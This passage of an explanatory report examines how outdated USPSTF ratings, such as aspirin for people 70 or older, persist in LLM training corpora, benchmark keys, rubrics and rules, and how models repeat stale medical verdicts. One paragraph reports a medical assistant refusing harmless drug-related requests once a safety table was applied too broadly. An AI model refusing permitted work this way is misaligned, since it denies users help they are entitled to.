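| Low-dose CT for lung cancer, people with a heavy smoking history | I (2004) | B (2021) | The patient misses a useful scan and free coverage |
| Starting aspirin at 70 or older | I (2016) | D (2022) | The patient treats a harmful choice as an open one |
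| Questions about drug use, adults | I (2008) | B (2020) | The patient misses a recommended service and free coverage |
| Questions about drug use, adolescents | I (2008) | I (2020) | Right rating, wrong date |
| Screening for iron deficiency anemia in pregnancy | B (2006) | I (2024) | False recommendation and false claim to coverage |
| Scoliosis screening, ages 10 to 18 | D (2004) | I (2018) | False advice against a service |
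| Screening for vitamin D deficiency, adults | I (2014) | I (2021) | Right rating, wrong date |
| High-dose vitamin D and calcium against fractures, postmenopausal women | I (2018) | I (2018), with a draft D from 2024 | Nothing yet; the likelier error is to report the draft as final |

Of these outdated ratings, I statements do the most harm. Readers of the two most important ones, on lung scans and aspirin, miss conclusions that large trials have since supported. Outdated B and D grades mislead readers about how much the panel knows, but the services they cover probably do less good or harm.

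Coverage errors are the easiest to check, because insurers publish lists. *USPSTF A and B Recommendations* (2025), from the Hawaii health insurer HMAA, gives the release date of each current recommendation and uses a footnote symbol to mark services whose previous grade was also an A or B. If a service has no symbol, a member who remembers its older rating may not know that it is now free.

### How often ratings move

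Published counts are few and cover different things. In its infographic, NIH counts eleven I statements that the task force changed to definite grades between 2010 and 2019. Nine became a B, one a C (advice on skin cancer prevention for adults over 24) and one a D (the prostate test). The average wait was 8.4 years. NIH doesn't give the number of I statements that could have changed, but if there were always about 50, eleven in ten years is roughly 2 percent a year. NIH was counting successes of research funding, so the total excludes changes from a definite grade to an I statement, like those for iron and scoliosis.

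In 2011 the task force named eleven topics on which new studies would probably lead to a recommendation. According to *Clinical prevention shorthand*, four of them no longer had an I (insufficient evidence) rating by January 2022. Counting only final ratings, the number was three. The post gives aspirin for people over 80 a D, but that rating was still a draft, and the 2016 I rating stayed in force until April. Someone who used to work on these reviews mistook the draft for a final rating, so others surely will too.

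The December 2020 list allows a more direct estimate. At least three of its 54 entries (about 6 percent) had changed rating by November 2026. Two are the aspirin entries, one for people under 50 and one for people 70 or older. The third is 3D mammography as the main screening test for breast cancer, which the task force accepted in 2024 as an alternative to ordinary digital mammography.

The timing of the changes supports a low figure. All 54 ratings were still in place in August 2021, when the National Academies compiled their table. In 2022 the task force revisited 19 recommendations and made a major revision only to the one on aspirin, according to MDedge. The interruption then slowed the work further, and the task force issued no recommendations in the early months of 2026, according to two of its former chairs (Krist and Barry, 2026, *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force at a Crossroads*).

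Counting three changes involves some judgment, because the entry for people under 50 changed only for those aged 40 to 49 at raised risk. A stricter rule would exclude it, leaving two of 54. More importantly, the task force has reviewed only about 30 of the entries since the list appeared, so many of the others have had no chance to change. Three changes in about 30 completed reviews is about one in ten. According to MDedge, reviews are usually six to seven years apart and significant changes are rare.

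Someone who assumed that every I rating on the 2020 list was out of date would be wrong roughly 95% of the time. But the share of ratings that changed is a poor measure of harm, because a single change can affect many people. The aspirin rating for people aged 70 or older is only one of the 54 entries, but it concerns tens of millions of Americans.

I statements aren't becoming less common, either. *Clinical prevention shorthand* estimates that about a third of the task force's recommendation statements had an I at the end of 2010. In May 2025, 41 percent of individual recommendations had one. New topics often start with an I, as autism screening did in 2016.

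## How old ratings enter a model's pretraining data

When the task force replaced its 2016 aspirin rating, it could correct only its own website. Other organizations had already copied the old rating into their own documents, and any of those documents can end up in a developer's pretraining data.

### Where the copies are

Medical journals that publish the task force's statements leave an old article unchanged when a new one replaces it. Other journals summarize the advice for their own readers, as Ebell did for family doctors in 2017. A textbook keeps the rating until its next edition, and the old edition stays in libraries. A clinic may leave a patient leaflet on its website for years, and an insurer may post a new coverage policy without taking down the old one. Nobody seems to have counted such copies for any rating, but few of the people who made them have a reason to edit them.

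In the December 2020 list from NIH, the entry for aspirin at 70 or older copies the task force's full sentence about "the current evidence" without its date of issue. Below it, the page lists twelve research gaps, including the benefits and harms of aspirin in people 70 or older, although the ASPREE trial had reported on these two years earlier. The University of North Texas keeps the page in its web archive, which preserves pages as they were, so nobody will ever correct this copy.

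### Crawled pages and their dates

Developers gather most pretraining text from the web in bulk. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organization that repeatedly downloads a large sample of the web and releases each round as a "dump". Dolma, an open corpus built for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, is typical. According to *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025), Common Crawl makes up about 81 percent of Dolma and academic papers about 2 percent.

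A crawled page carries its download date, which may be long after the text was written. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s. If a crawler downloaded NIH's aspirin entry in 2024, its 2016 rating would be dated 2024, and nothing in the entry would reveal the mistake. Even the crawl date makes little difference in ordinary pretraining, because developers mix text from all periods together, as *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes.

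New dumps also contain a lot of old text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) searched all of RedPajama, an open corpus that includes a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, for passages that closely matched some version of a Wikipedia article. More than 80 percent of the matches were to versions from before 2023, and most of these came from Common Crawl pages.

Corpus builders run software to remove duplicates, but it misses many. Cheng and colleagues found pairs of documents that differed only in spacing or only in citation numbers. A leaflet that puts the aspirin rating into plain English shares few words with the original, so a filter that looks for matching text is unlikely to catch it.

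### Counting Cochrane reviews in Dolma

Vladika and colleagues checked whether older medical findings take up more of Dolma, a training corpus, than newer ones. They took the titles of 16,501 Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. They used Infini-gram, a search tool that counts exact phrases in very large corpora, to count how often each title appears in Dolma. (The name of the Cochrane journal appears 144,493 times.) They grouped the counts by the year of the review.

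Both the mean and the median count fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. Because the median fell too, the trend isn't just the result of a few famous old reviews raising the mean. The researchers' explanation, that older reviews have had longer to spread across the web, is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The count shows that older reviews appeared more often in one corpus. It is weaker evidence about outdated conclusions, because a title in a reference list doesn't include what the review concluded. Cochrane also often keeps the same title when it updates a review, so a title search can't reliably compare how often the old and new versions are mentioned, which would be the relevant comparison for superseded ratings.

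Vladika and colleagues may also have searched the wrong corpus. They treated version 1.7 of Dolma as the training data of OLMo 2, but *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) names two other collections, olmo-mix and dolmino-mix. The collections may well overlap, but a count in one can only estimate the count in another. No count of mentions can prove what a model learned, even though the models in *Facts Fade Fast* did score lower on questions from newer reviews.

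van Adrichem and colleagues made a count of their own that fits the pattern. They looked for the phrase "In" followed by a year in the data for OLMo 2, which runs to 2023. The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. People keep writing about 2008 long after it is over, so the count doesn't date the passages, but it does give an idea of how much of the text is about the past.

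### Repetition and conflicting text

The number of copies matters because models recall frequent facts better. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares how often facts appear in the training text with how well OLMo recalls them at six points during pretraining. Frequency strongly predicted recall, and the link appeared early in training and grew stronger.

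Unlike those facts, the aspirin rating has a conflicting version. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models on texts that contradicted one another. The models learned more readily from formal texts, from texts with fewer spelling errors, and more generally from texts whose features matched the majority of the data. None of this favors the 2022 rating, because the task force wrote both statements in the same formal style, and if old copies are the majority, the tendency to follow the majority works against the new one.

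*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports the more hopeful finding that models trained on contradictory answers still tend to give the correct one. The paper suggests this is because errors are usually erratic, and a model can't easily compress what it can't predict. The same reasoning implies that models would learn a false but coherent system of answers. A superseded rating, which was true when people wrote it down, is a very coherent error because most copies use nearly the same sentence and give the same reasons for it.

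A small invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose a corpus contains 500 passages about starting aspirin at 70 or older:

- 400 copies of the old rating, an I;
- 60 copies of the new rating, a D;
- 40 mentions that give a rating but no date.

A model that ignored dates and reproduced these frequencies would answer "insufficient evidence" at least 80 percent of the time (400 out of 500), or 88 percent if all 40 undated mentions repeated the old rating. If the model always gave its most likely answer, it would give the old rating every time. Even if every undated mention supported the new rating, mentions of the old one would still outnumber it 400 to 100.

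A real model's output depends on more than a simple count, and the order of training can affect it. OLMo 2's second training stage uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text than the first. van Adrichem and colleagues used the verb tense each model produces after phrases such as "In 2021 there" to estimate which year it treats as the present. During the second stage, the estimate moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller OLMo 2 model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. So a modest amount of recent text late in training can shift the verb tense a model produces, though nobody has shown the same for a medical rating.

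### What a stated cutoff covers

A model with a training cutoff of December 2023 may not reflect a rating from April 2022, because the cutoff is the date of the newest text in the corpus and the model may have learned mostly from older text.

Cheng and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a resource, such as Wikipedia, that a model matches best. To find it for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff.

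The RedPajama model's effective cutoff was around mid-2019, although its corpus contained all of Wikipedia as of March 2023. Models trained on another corpus, the Pile, had an effective cutoff that matched the date of its Wikipedia copy, March 2020. The Pile included that copy three times. A model trained on a deduplicated Pile, without the extra copies, had an earlier effective cutoff. Removing duplicates can therefore make a model's knowledge older if the duplicates were the newest text.

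van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the method on five later models, all with a stated cutoff of December 2023.

| Model | Best-matching Wikipedia version | Months before stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | October 2018 | 62 |
| OLMo 2 7B | September 2018 | 63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | November 2020 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | May 2019 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | May 2019 | 55 |

The set of Wikipedia versions ends in April 2023, so a gap of eight months was unavoidable, but the actual gaps are far larger. In every case, the task force gave aspirin its D rating after the best-matching Wikipedia version and before the stated cutoff. The verb-tense estimates for the same models were much closer to the stated cutoff, at 2022 to 2024, so a chatbot can have the year about right and still have learned most of its facts from older pages.

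For New York Times articles, unlike Wikipedia pages, Cheng and colleagues found that the effective cutoffs of the models they could check agreed with the stated ones. A newspaper publishes an article once, while Wikipedia's editors keep revising the same page. Guideline ratings resemble both. The 2022 statement was a new document, which a model could learn right up to its cutoff, but copies of the 2016 statement stayed online.

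Tests on newer models mostly use one-off events. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events and looked for dates at which the scores dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024. Its average score was 1.25 out of 2 before the first drop and 0.93 between the two. The researchers suspect that Anthropic trained the model on text up to early 2023 and then added selected newer material. But models from Moonshot, Mistral and Google also have a drop in the second half of February 2023, so a shared cause, perhaps in the questions themselves, is at least as likely.

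Testing a model is a more reliable way to find its knowledge cutoff than asking it. Grok-4's answer was November 2023, a year earlier than the date its developer declares, but Pęzik and colleagues found that its knowledge extended to late 2024.

The most recent measurements are more favorable to the developers. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 9,000 questions about financial facts, sorted by the month each fact became public. For the five models with a stated knowledge cutoff, the measured cutoff was zero to four months later than the stated one. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest difference, with a stated cutoff in February 2026 and a measured one in June. Two developers also qualify their stated cutoffs. Google warns that for some subjects Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge goes only to January 2025, 14 months before its general cutoff. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the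 limit of Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of its training data.

These results concern facts that were new in a particular month, such as an interest rate decision, so the web had no earlier answer to the same question for the model to learn instead. A stated cutoff is therefore a fairly good guide to whether a current model could have seen the 2022 aspirin rating, but it poorly predicts which of the two ratings the model will give.

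### Putting dates into the training text

One remedy is to put a date in front of each passage before training, as Dhingra and colleagues did in 2022. According to Faro and colleagues, the model could then vary its output with the date, and developers could update it with newer dated text.

In the invented example, accurate dates would reverse the outcome. Only the 60 copies of the D rating would be dated April 2022 or later, so a model asked for the current rating would have 60 passages supporting the D rating and none supporting the I rating.

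Crawl dates would help much less. If the 40 undated mentions all repeat the old rating and a crawler collected them after April 2022, the D rating would lead by only 60 to 40. If the crawler had also revisited 20 of the 400 old copies after that date, or 5 percent, the two ratings would tie. With 100 revisited copies, the old rating would lead by 140 to 60. New dumps contain so much old text that the revisited share could easily reach 5 percent.

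Direct evidence shows that a misleading date can change a model's answer, but the evidence comes from documents supplied with the question, not from pretraining. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two versions of a Wikipedia page, swapping the collection dates without changing the text. In five open-weight models, the share of answers that matched the later version fell by 38 to 51 percentage points.

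Recent pretraining experiments have mostly separated text by period instead of labeling it. Faro and colleagues trained six small models, each on two years of web text between 2013 and 2024, and combined their predictions. For a question about a given year, the system leaves out every model trained on later text. This cut errors from future knowledge by up to 15 percent. Average accuracy on general tests was 49.6 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for a single model trained on all the text. On a test of dated facts, the combined models also gave fewer outdated answers than ordinary models of similar size. But for a question about the present, the system uses all six models, so the one trained on text from 2015 and 2016 still contributes to the answer on aspirin.

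Yan and colleagues trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs one year apart from 2013 to 2024. They wanted to test stock predictions without letting a model learn the outcome in advance, so their method excludes text from after each cutoff and keeps older text. Both teams sorted pages by crawl date, which is good enough for that purpose because a page can't contain anything written after its download. Sorting this way doesn't filter out old ratings, because a page downloaded in 2024 may contain a rating from any earlier year.

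All of these methods require extra training or access to a model's internals, so developers can use them but a hospital that pays for a closed model cannot. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) notes these requirements in earlier work on aligning answers with a chosen year.

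## How fine-tuning data, answer keys and written rules carry old ratings

A model pretrained on text containing both aspirin ratings could give either one. Developers then train it further on examples of the answers they want. If the people who prepared those examples used the 2016 statement, this training can make the model consistently give the old rating, even where the pretraining text mostly supported the new one.

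An old rating can enter training through example answers, the answer keys and rubrics developers use for scoring, or written rules for judging answers. Nobody seems to have traced an I statement through any of these routes. The available evidence is about other medical facts, so applying it to I statements is an inference.

### Example answers

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, listed the training data of general-purpose medical models and found that developers had fine-tuned most of the models on medical question-answering datasets. Suppose one of those datasets contains a 2018 question about aspirin for a healthy 72-year-old, with "the evidence is insufficient" as the correct answer. Fine-tuning on that example makes the model more likely to give that answer, and the example may not show when the answer was correct.

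Putting a date in the question may not help much. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) fine-tuned commercial models on news questions, such as the temperature at a Los Angeles baseball game on 8 September 2024. The OpenAI models learned the answers almost perfectly. When the researchers moved the year into the future, so that the right response was to decline, the same models got only 4 to 10 percent of the questions right. One model still answered 103 degrees for a game that hadn't happened yet. A model fine-tuned on a question that begins "In 2018" could plausibly give the same answer for 2026.

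### Answer keys

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which developers use to compare models. MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, takes its questions from the US medical licensing exam. An outdated key does harm if developers pick the model version that scores best on it or train a model by rewarding answers that match it.

Test questions can also leak into training text, because the benchmarks are public. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models only the answer choices from three medical benchmarks and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The best model succeeded 27 percent of the time. Some of those successes may be good guesses based on distinctive answer choices, so the result suggests earlier exposure to the questions but doesn't prove it.

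The same researchers had a language model audit 612 answer keys from MedQA and three similar benchmarks. After a second review, 125 of its objections stood:

- 63 questions were ambiguous;
- 37 had another defensible answer;
- 22 had a wrong key;
- 3 had an outdated key.

The audit was poorly suited to finding outdated keys, so its rate of three in 612, or half a percent, is weak evidence that they are rare. Most of the 612 were questions that the models had missed or disagreed about. A model that has learned an outdated answer agrees with the outdated key, so such a question would tend to fall among the 1,448 that every model got right. The audit covered 60 of those and found no faulty keys. If the 60 were a random sample, that result is still compatible with about 70 faulty keys among the 1,448. The auditing model may also have learned some of the old answers.

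Other audits have found many errors, mostly of other kinds. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practicing physician reviewed samples from MedQA and other benchmarks and found missing images, missing units and some clinically misleading answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automated audit flagged 27 percent of the test answers in MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations. Recurring errors included misread patient data and wrong arithmetic, which were there from the start. The researchers published recomputed answers.

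Answer keys can be corrected, and a few benchmarks keep a record of the corrections. *ClinicalBench* (2026) changed 54 reference answers between its first and second versions and released both, so readers can tell which key a score is based on. The same practice would work for evidence ratings that have changed, as long as someone notices the change.

### Scoring rubrics

OpenAI's HealthBench tests longer, conversational answers that can't be scored against a single correct choice, so it uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria that each carry points. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the parts of a rubric as a criterion, a positive or negative point value, and a note of whether a given response met the criterion, but lists no date or source. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench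 for having no formal link between its criteria and the medical evidence. Without that link, a maintainer may have to search all 48,562 criteria by topic and judge each match to find the ones a new guideline affects.

A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks. According to *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026), the score for each task is the points earned divided by the positive points available, and the average is limited to the range from 0 to 1. To see the effect of an old criterion, suppose a rubric for the aspirin question gives 5 points for stating that the evidence is insufficient and 10 points for other good qualities.

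- A stale answer that is otherwise good scores 15/15, or 1.00.
- An equally good answer with the 2022 rating scores 10/15, or 0.67.
- If the rubric also deducts 5 points for advising against aspirin, the correct answer scores 5/15, or 0.33.

A developer who trained a model to raise this score would be training it away from the rating in force.

Checking rubric scores against physicians' judgments wouldn't necessarily expose an old rating. Kaul and Khurshid point out that the data used to test HealthBench's automated grader contain no ground truth beyond clinicians' opinions. Clinicians labeled whether answers met particular criteria, such as containing no incorrect facts. About 91 percent of the labels came from examples that exactly two clinicians judged. If both remembered the 2016 aspirin rating, they could agree that an answer with the 2022 rating was wrong.

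Newer benchmarks deal with changing guidelines and evidence more directly. *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, scores answers separately on agreement with guidelines and on how they handle evolving evidence. Graders still have to know which guideline is in force.

Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, instead rebuild the criteria from a source with dated editions. Their software compared the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work, and produced 630 test cases on 140 topics that had changed. The criteria follow the newer edition. This seems the most promising approach so far, because the builders can run the software again after the next update without asking experts to rewrite every rubric. It is weaker for I statements, though, because BMJ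 Best Practice supplies expert opinion where evidence is scarce. A criterion drawn from it could therefore reward definite advice on a service that the task force rates I.

### From a rating to a rule

Developers can also write down principles, have a model criticize and revise draft answers to fit them, and then fine-tune on the revised answers. Principles for medical questions could come from guidelines, but they need to be short, so somebody has to condense the guideline first. For example, a developer might condense the 2016 aspirin rating into a principle.

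| Stage | Text | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | USPSTF, 2016: for adults 70 or older, the evidence is insufficient to judge the benefits and harms of starting aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. Grade I. | |
| Working note | Evidence is insufficient for aspirin over 70 (2016). | The issuer, the grade letter, "starting", and the limit to people who have never had a heart attack or stroke |
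| Rule, cautious writer | Do not recommend aspirin over 70. | The date and the reason |
| Rule, permissive writer | Leave aspirin over 70 to the patient. | The date and the reason |

The person who writes the note probably considers it a harmless abbreviation. The next person has to turn it into an instruction, but "insufficient" doesn't specify what a model should do. A cautious rule reads like a D grade and a permissive one like a C, though the task force gave neither. A model that applies either rule would rewrite an answer that correctly reported the I rating.

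When the D rating is issued in April 2022, a maintainer who searches the rules for "USPSTF", "2016" or "insufficient" finds nothing to update. The permissive rule now conflicts with the current rating. The cautious rule partly agrees with it by coincidence, but leaves out people aged 60 to 69, whom the new rating covers. Read literally, the cautious rule also applies to a 75-year-old who takes aspirin because she has already had a heart attack, whom neither the old nor the new statement covers. Even if someone corrects the rule, a model already trained on it won't change until the developer retrains it with new examples.

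Kaul and Khurshid found a model making the same error as in the cautious rule, treating a lack of evidence as a finding against a treatment, while it checked an answer key. They wrote a question about a patient whose pancreatitis had cleared up on ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. The correct choice was that the drug is effective "with low certainty". They then used a published checking procedure in which a Gemini model compares the proposed answer with the drug's official label. The label covers only approved uses, and the model accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer. When the researchers added the published case report, the model chose the low-certainty answer. This is a single case that they built to expose the problem.

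A rule can also cause errors when its scope is lost. Cruz and Rey-Blanco built a medical assistant for the company TietAI and gave it a short table of dangerous combinations, such as the diarrhea drug loperamide for a patient with a fever. The assistant looks up the table while answering and isn't trained on it. At first the table applied only to writing tasks, such as translating a prescription. When the developers extended it to every kind of task, the assistant's score fell by 13.8 percentage points in a trial of 50 cases, because it began refusing harmless requests that only mentioned a drug. They fixed this by specifying when the table applies. Only one entry in their published summary of the table includes an issuer and a year.

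Developers also cannot safely rely on a model to revise the rules after each update. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model that was given both the old recommendation and the new text. The model kept outdated content in 10.7 percent of cases where the strength or certainty had changed, compared with 3.0 percent where the guideline had only added something.

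A better rule would keep what the short ones lose:

> The USPSTF's final statement of April 2022 recommends against starting aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke at age 60 or older (grade D). The recommendation applies to people with no known cardiovascular disease and no raised risk of bleeding. It does not cover people who already take aspirin. Anyone using this rule should first check for a later final statement.

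It can still go out of date, but a maintainer can find it by issuer, topic or year. The alternative is a rule that contains no rating at all:

> When someone asks whether to start a preventive service, find the latest final USPSTF statement on that service for the person's age and health. Report its grade and date. If the grade is I, say that the evidence is insufficient, and do not turn this into advice for or against the service.

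This one works for every topic and doesn't need updating when a rating changes. However, it depends on retrieval, so a model answering closed-book can't follow it and would have to fall back on whatever it learned in training.

### Teaching a model the new rating

More training is the obvious remedy for an old rating already in a model's weights. Wu and colleagues ran an early test of this on models from 2024, which companies have since replaced. They collected 125 real changes in medical guidance and sampled 50 that each model did not already follow. They then used OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services to teach the models these changes as short questions and answers. Afterward, they asked the same questions again and also presented each change as a brief patient case.

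GPT-4o mini did best, with 96 percent on the original questions and 54 percent on the patient cases. GPT-4o scored 72 and 30 percent, and neither of Google's two models got above 26 percent on either test. The average for patient cases across all five models was about 32 percent. The paper's headline figure of 19 percent is lower because it also includes changes to computer code, which the models learned far less well. All these scores are on the high side because the researchers report each model's best score across several lengths of training.

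In one example, the age for routine vaccination of otherwise healthy adults against RSV, a respiratory virus, had risen from 60 to 75, and GPT-4o learned to answer "75 years". But when the researchers described a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60. A model taught that aspirin has a D grade could likewise give the right grade when asked for it, but still give the 2016 answer when a patient asks what to do.

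*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) later found much the same gap in newer models, though small ones. It tested 12 ways of updating five models with 283 findings from cancer trials published since 2025. Each finding compares two treatments, and the model must classify the first as superior, inferior or no different. Some methods were forms of continual training, in which the developer keeps fine-tuning the model as new facts arrive. Others were forms of knowledge editing, which aims to change single facts by altering selected weights or attaching a separate memory. MEMOIR, which uses such a memory, was the strongest editing method. The table gives the change in score after the update, in percentage points.

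| Test | Continual training (average) | MEMOIR |
|---|---|---|
| The question used for the update | +49 | +60 |
| The same question, reworded | +36 | +51 |
| The two treatments in reverse order | +19 | +14 |
| Open-ended comparison | Near 0 | −1 |
| Advice on treating a patient | Near 0 | −2 |

The last two rows are the closest to what patients and doctors ask, and the updates made almost no difference there. The models improved by 20 to 50 points when the researchers gave them the correct evidence, so the difficulty of the tasks doesn't by itself explain the result. GRACE, another editing method, gained 46 points on the original question but half a point when the question was reworded.

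The updates also had side effects. As new batches arrived, models updated by continual training lost 20 to 30 points on facts they had learned earlier, and those updated with MEMOIR lost 32. Methods that rewrite selected weights did the most damage. They disturbed neighboring facts about cancer and lowered scores on open-ended comparisons by as much as 59 points. Continual training harmed general abilities less.

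MedKIT has no label for insufficient evidence, and "no difference" means something else, so it can't be used to measure how well a model would learn that a rating had changed from I to D. Guideline updates are also more complicated than single findings. The 2022 aspirin statement changed the advice for several age groups at once, and *MedREK* (2025) points out that medical editing methods mostly handle one change at a time.

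Training on whole guidelines hasn't clearly done better. *MedGUIDE* (2025) fine-tuned several models on 55 decision trees from cancer guidelines. Most improved only marginally, though one with a low starting score nearly doubled it. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) continued pretraining on material generated from 178 national guidelines. It cut each guideline off at 120,000 characters to fit the models that generated the material, although the longest had more than 915,000. The main recommendations are in the opening parts, so the cut may remove few of them, but any discussion of evidence gaps near the end of a long guideline would be missing.

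Studies differ on whether further training makes models forget what they learned earlier. In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on one biomedical task after another made models worse at the earlier ones. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports no such loss in German clinical models, and in several cases a small gain. The second result concerns general skills such as arithmetic and common-sense reasoning, so both can be true. Neither result shows whether a model has lost a superseded fact.

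Unlearning is further training meant to make a model stop producing something it has learned. Published tests on superseded guideline ratings are hard to find. I statements look like a difficult case because the task force uses nearly the same sentence for all of them, and most are still in force. Training a model to stop saying that the evidence on aspirin is insufficient might also weaken its correct answer on vitamin D screening, much as the weight edits in MedKIT also affected neighboring facts.

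## What tests show about models that answer from memory

An old rating in the training data does harm only if models repeat it. To find out whether they do, researchers can ask closed-book questions about services whose rating has changed and sort the answers into those that give the new rating, the old rating, another wrong rating or no rating. For aspirin at 70 or older, the new rating is D, the old rating is I, and B would be another wrong rating. The stale share is the share of answers that give the old rating.

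The stale share, the percentage of answers that give the old rating, is hard to interpret without the percentages for the other ratings. A model that gives the old rating in 30 percent of its answers and other wrong ratings in 3 percent has probably learned the old one, while a model that gives every possible rating about equally often is probably guessing. Questions whose rating hasn't changed can't count toward the stale share, because their old and current ratings are the same.

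### Cochrane verdicts that changed

Vladika and colleagues, who counted Cochrane titles in the Dolma corpus, also tested models on the reviews' conclusions. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three labels: supported, refuted, or not enough information. The resulting set, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the research questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of those (a third). These 512 form a second set, MedChangeQA. Two annotators, one a physician, checked every label in it by hand.

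One of the questions is whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers wanted large, properly randomized trials before answering, so the label was "not enough information". By 2019 they thought antibiotics may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly, and the label became "supported".

The task force might still have given that 2019 evidence an I. Vladika and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to choose the label "supported" or "refuted" even when the reviewers had low certainty in their conclusion. The task force's grid always assigns an I when certainty is low. "Not enough information" is therefore narrower than the insufficient-evidence rating, and results for one apply only roughly to the other.

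The label changed for all 512 questions in the set. It went from "not enough information" to a definite verdict for 237 questions and the other way for 160. The remaining 115 switched between "supported" and "refuted". The set therefore has many cases like aspirin, and many like screening for iron deficiency anemia in pregnancy, where an I rating replaced a firm recommendation.

The researchers asked the questions of eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. The share of outdated answers ranged from 32.0 percent for OLMo 2 to 40.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3. They conclude that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge.

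### What guessing would score

Those percentages look less damning when compared with what a model with no medical knowledge would score. The table gives that score for four ways of answering, calculated from the label counts above.

| Way of answering | Matches the old verdict | Matches the new verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the three labels | 33% | 33% |
| Always "supported" | 30% | 43% |
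| Always "refuted" | 24% | 26% |
| Always "not enough information" | 46% | 31% |

All eight stale shares fall between 24 and 46 percent, the range these empty strategies cover. The average is 36.6 percent, about three points above random choice, and two models fell below it. A model that seldom says "not enough information" will also appear up to date, regardless of what it has learned, because that label was more common among the old verdicts.

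The paper's other measure, F1, is inconclusive. It combines how often a model is right when it uses a label with the share of cases deserving that label that it finds. Vladika and colleagues averaged F1 over the three labels, once with the old verdicts as the answer key and once with the new ones. Random guessing would score about 33 either way. The models scored 27 to 36 against the old verdicts and 26 to 35 against the new. Six models did better on the old verdicts, by 0.2 to 4.8 points. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 did better on the new ones, by 7.4 and 2.9 points.

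On the full set of 16,501 questions, the models scored 37 to 46, so they had learned something about Cochrane's findings. On the questions where the verdict had changed, they did little better than chance on either version. This points to a general lack of information at least as much as to outdated information.

The models' explanations are better evidence that their knowledge is outdated. When asked whether probiotics protect very premature babies from a dangerous bowel disease, Mistral's model said yes and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. Cochrane's 2023 version had withdrawn that conclusion and called for more trials. Vladika and colleagues read many wrong answers and found that outdated references were the most common explanation, but they don't give a count, and one of their printed examples doesn't fit. On preventive malaria drugs for people with sickle cell disease, the old verdict was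 "not enough information" and the new one is "supported". Llama 3.3 answered "refuted". They present this answer as outdated, but it matches neither version.

How readily a model answers "no evidence" also depends on the question. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, tested GPT-4o mini on 8,530 questions from Cochrane reviews. "No evidence" was the correct answer to 1,054 of them. GPT-4o mini gave that answer about 950 times, but only 181 of those answers were correct. GPT-5 did better but still identified only 37 percent of the "no evidence" cases. On a second set, drawn from the guideline documents of insurers and professional societies, GPT-4o mini made the opposite error, answering "no evidence" to a third of the questions whose answer was yes. A benchmark's stale share will shift with how readily models answer "no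 evidence", even if their medical knowledge stays the same.

Wang and Chen also cast some doubt on the finding that models do worse on newer reviews. In MedRevQA, average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any year before. Wang and Chen also used Cochrane reviews but found no significant effect of publication year on accuracy. Accuracy depended instead on how often other papers had cited the review, with GPT-5's rising from 59 percent for the least cited reviews to 79 percent for the most cited. The two teams used different scores, which may explain part of the disagreement. If citations matter more than date, a famous new trial might displace an old rating faster than its date would suggest.

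### Guidelines with an old and a new answer

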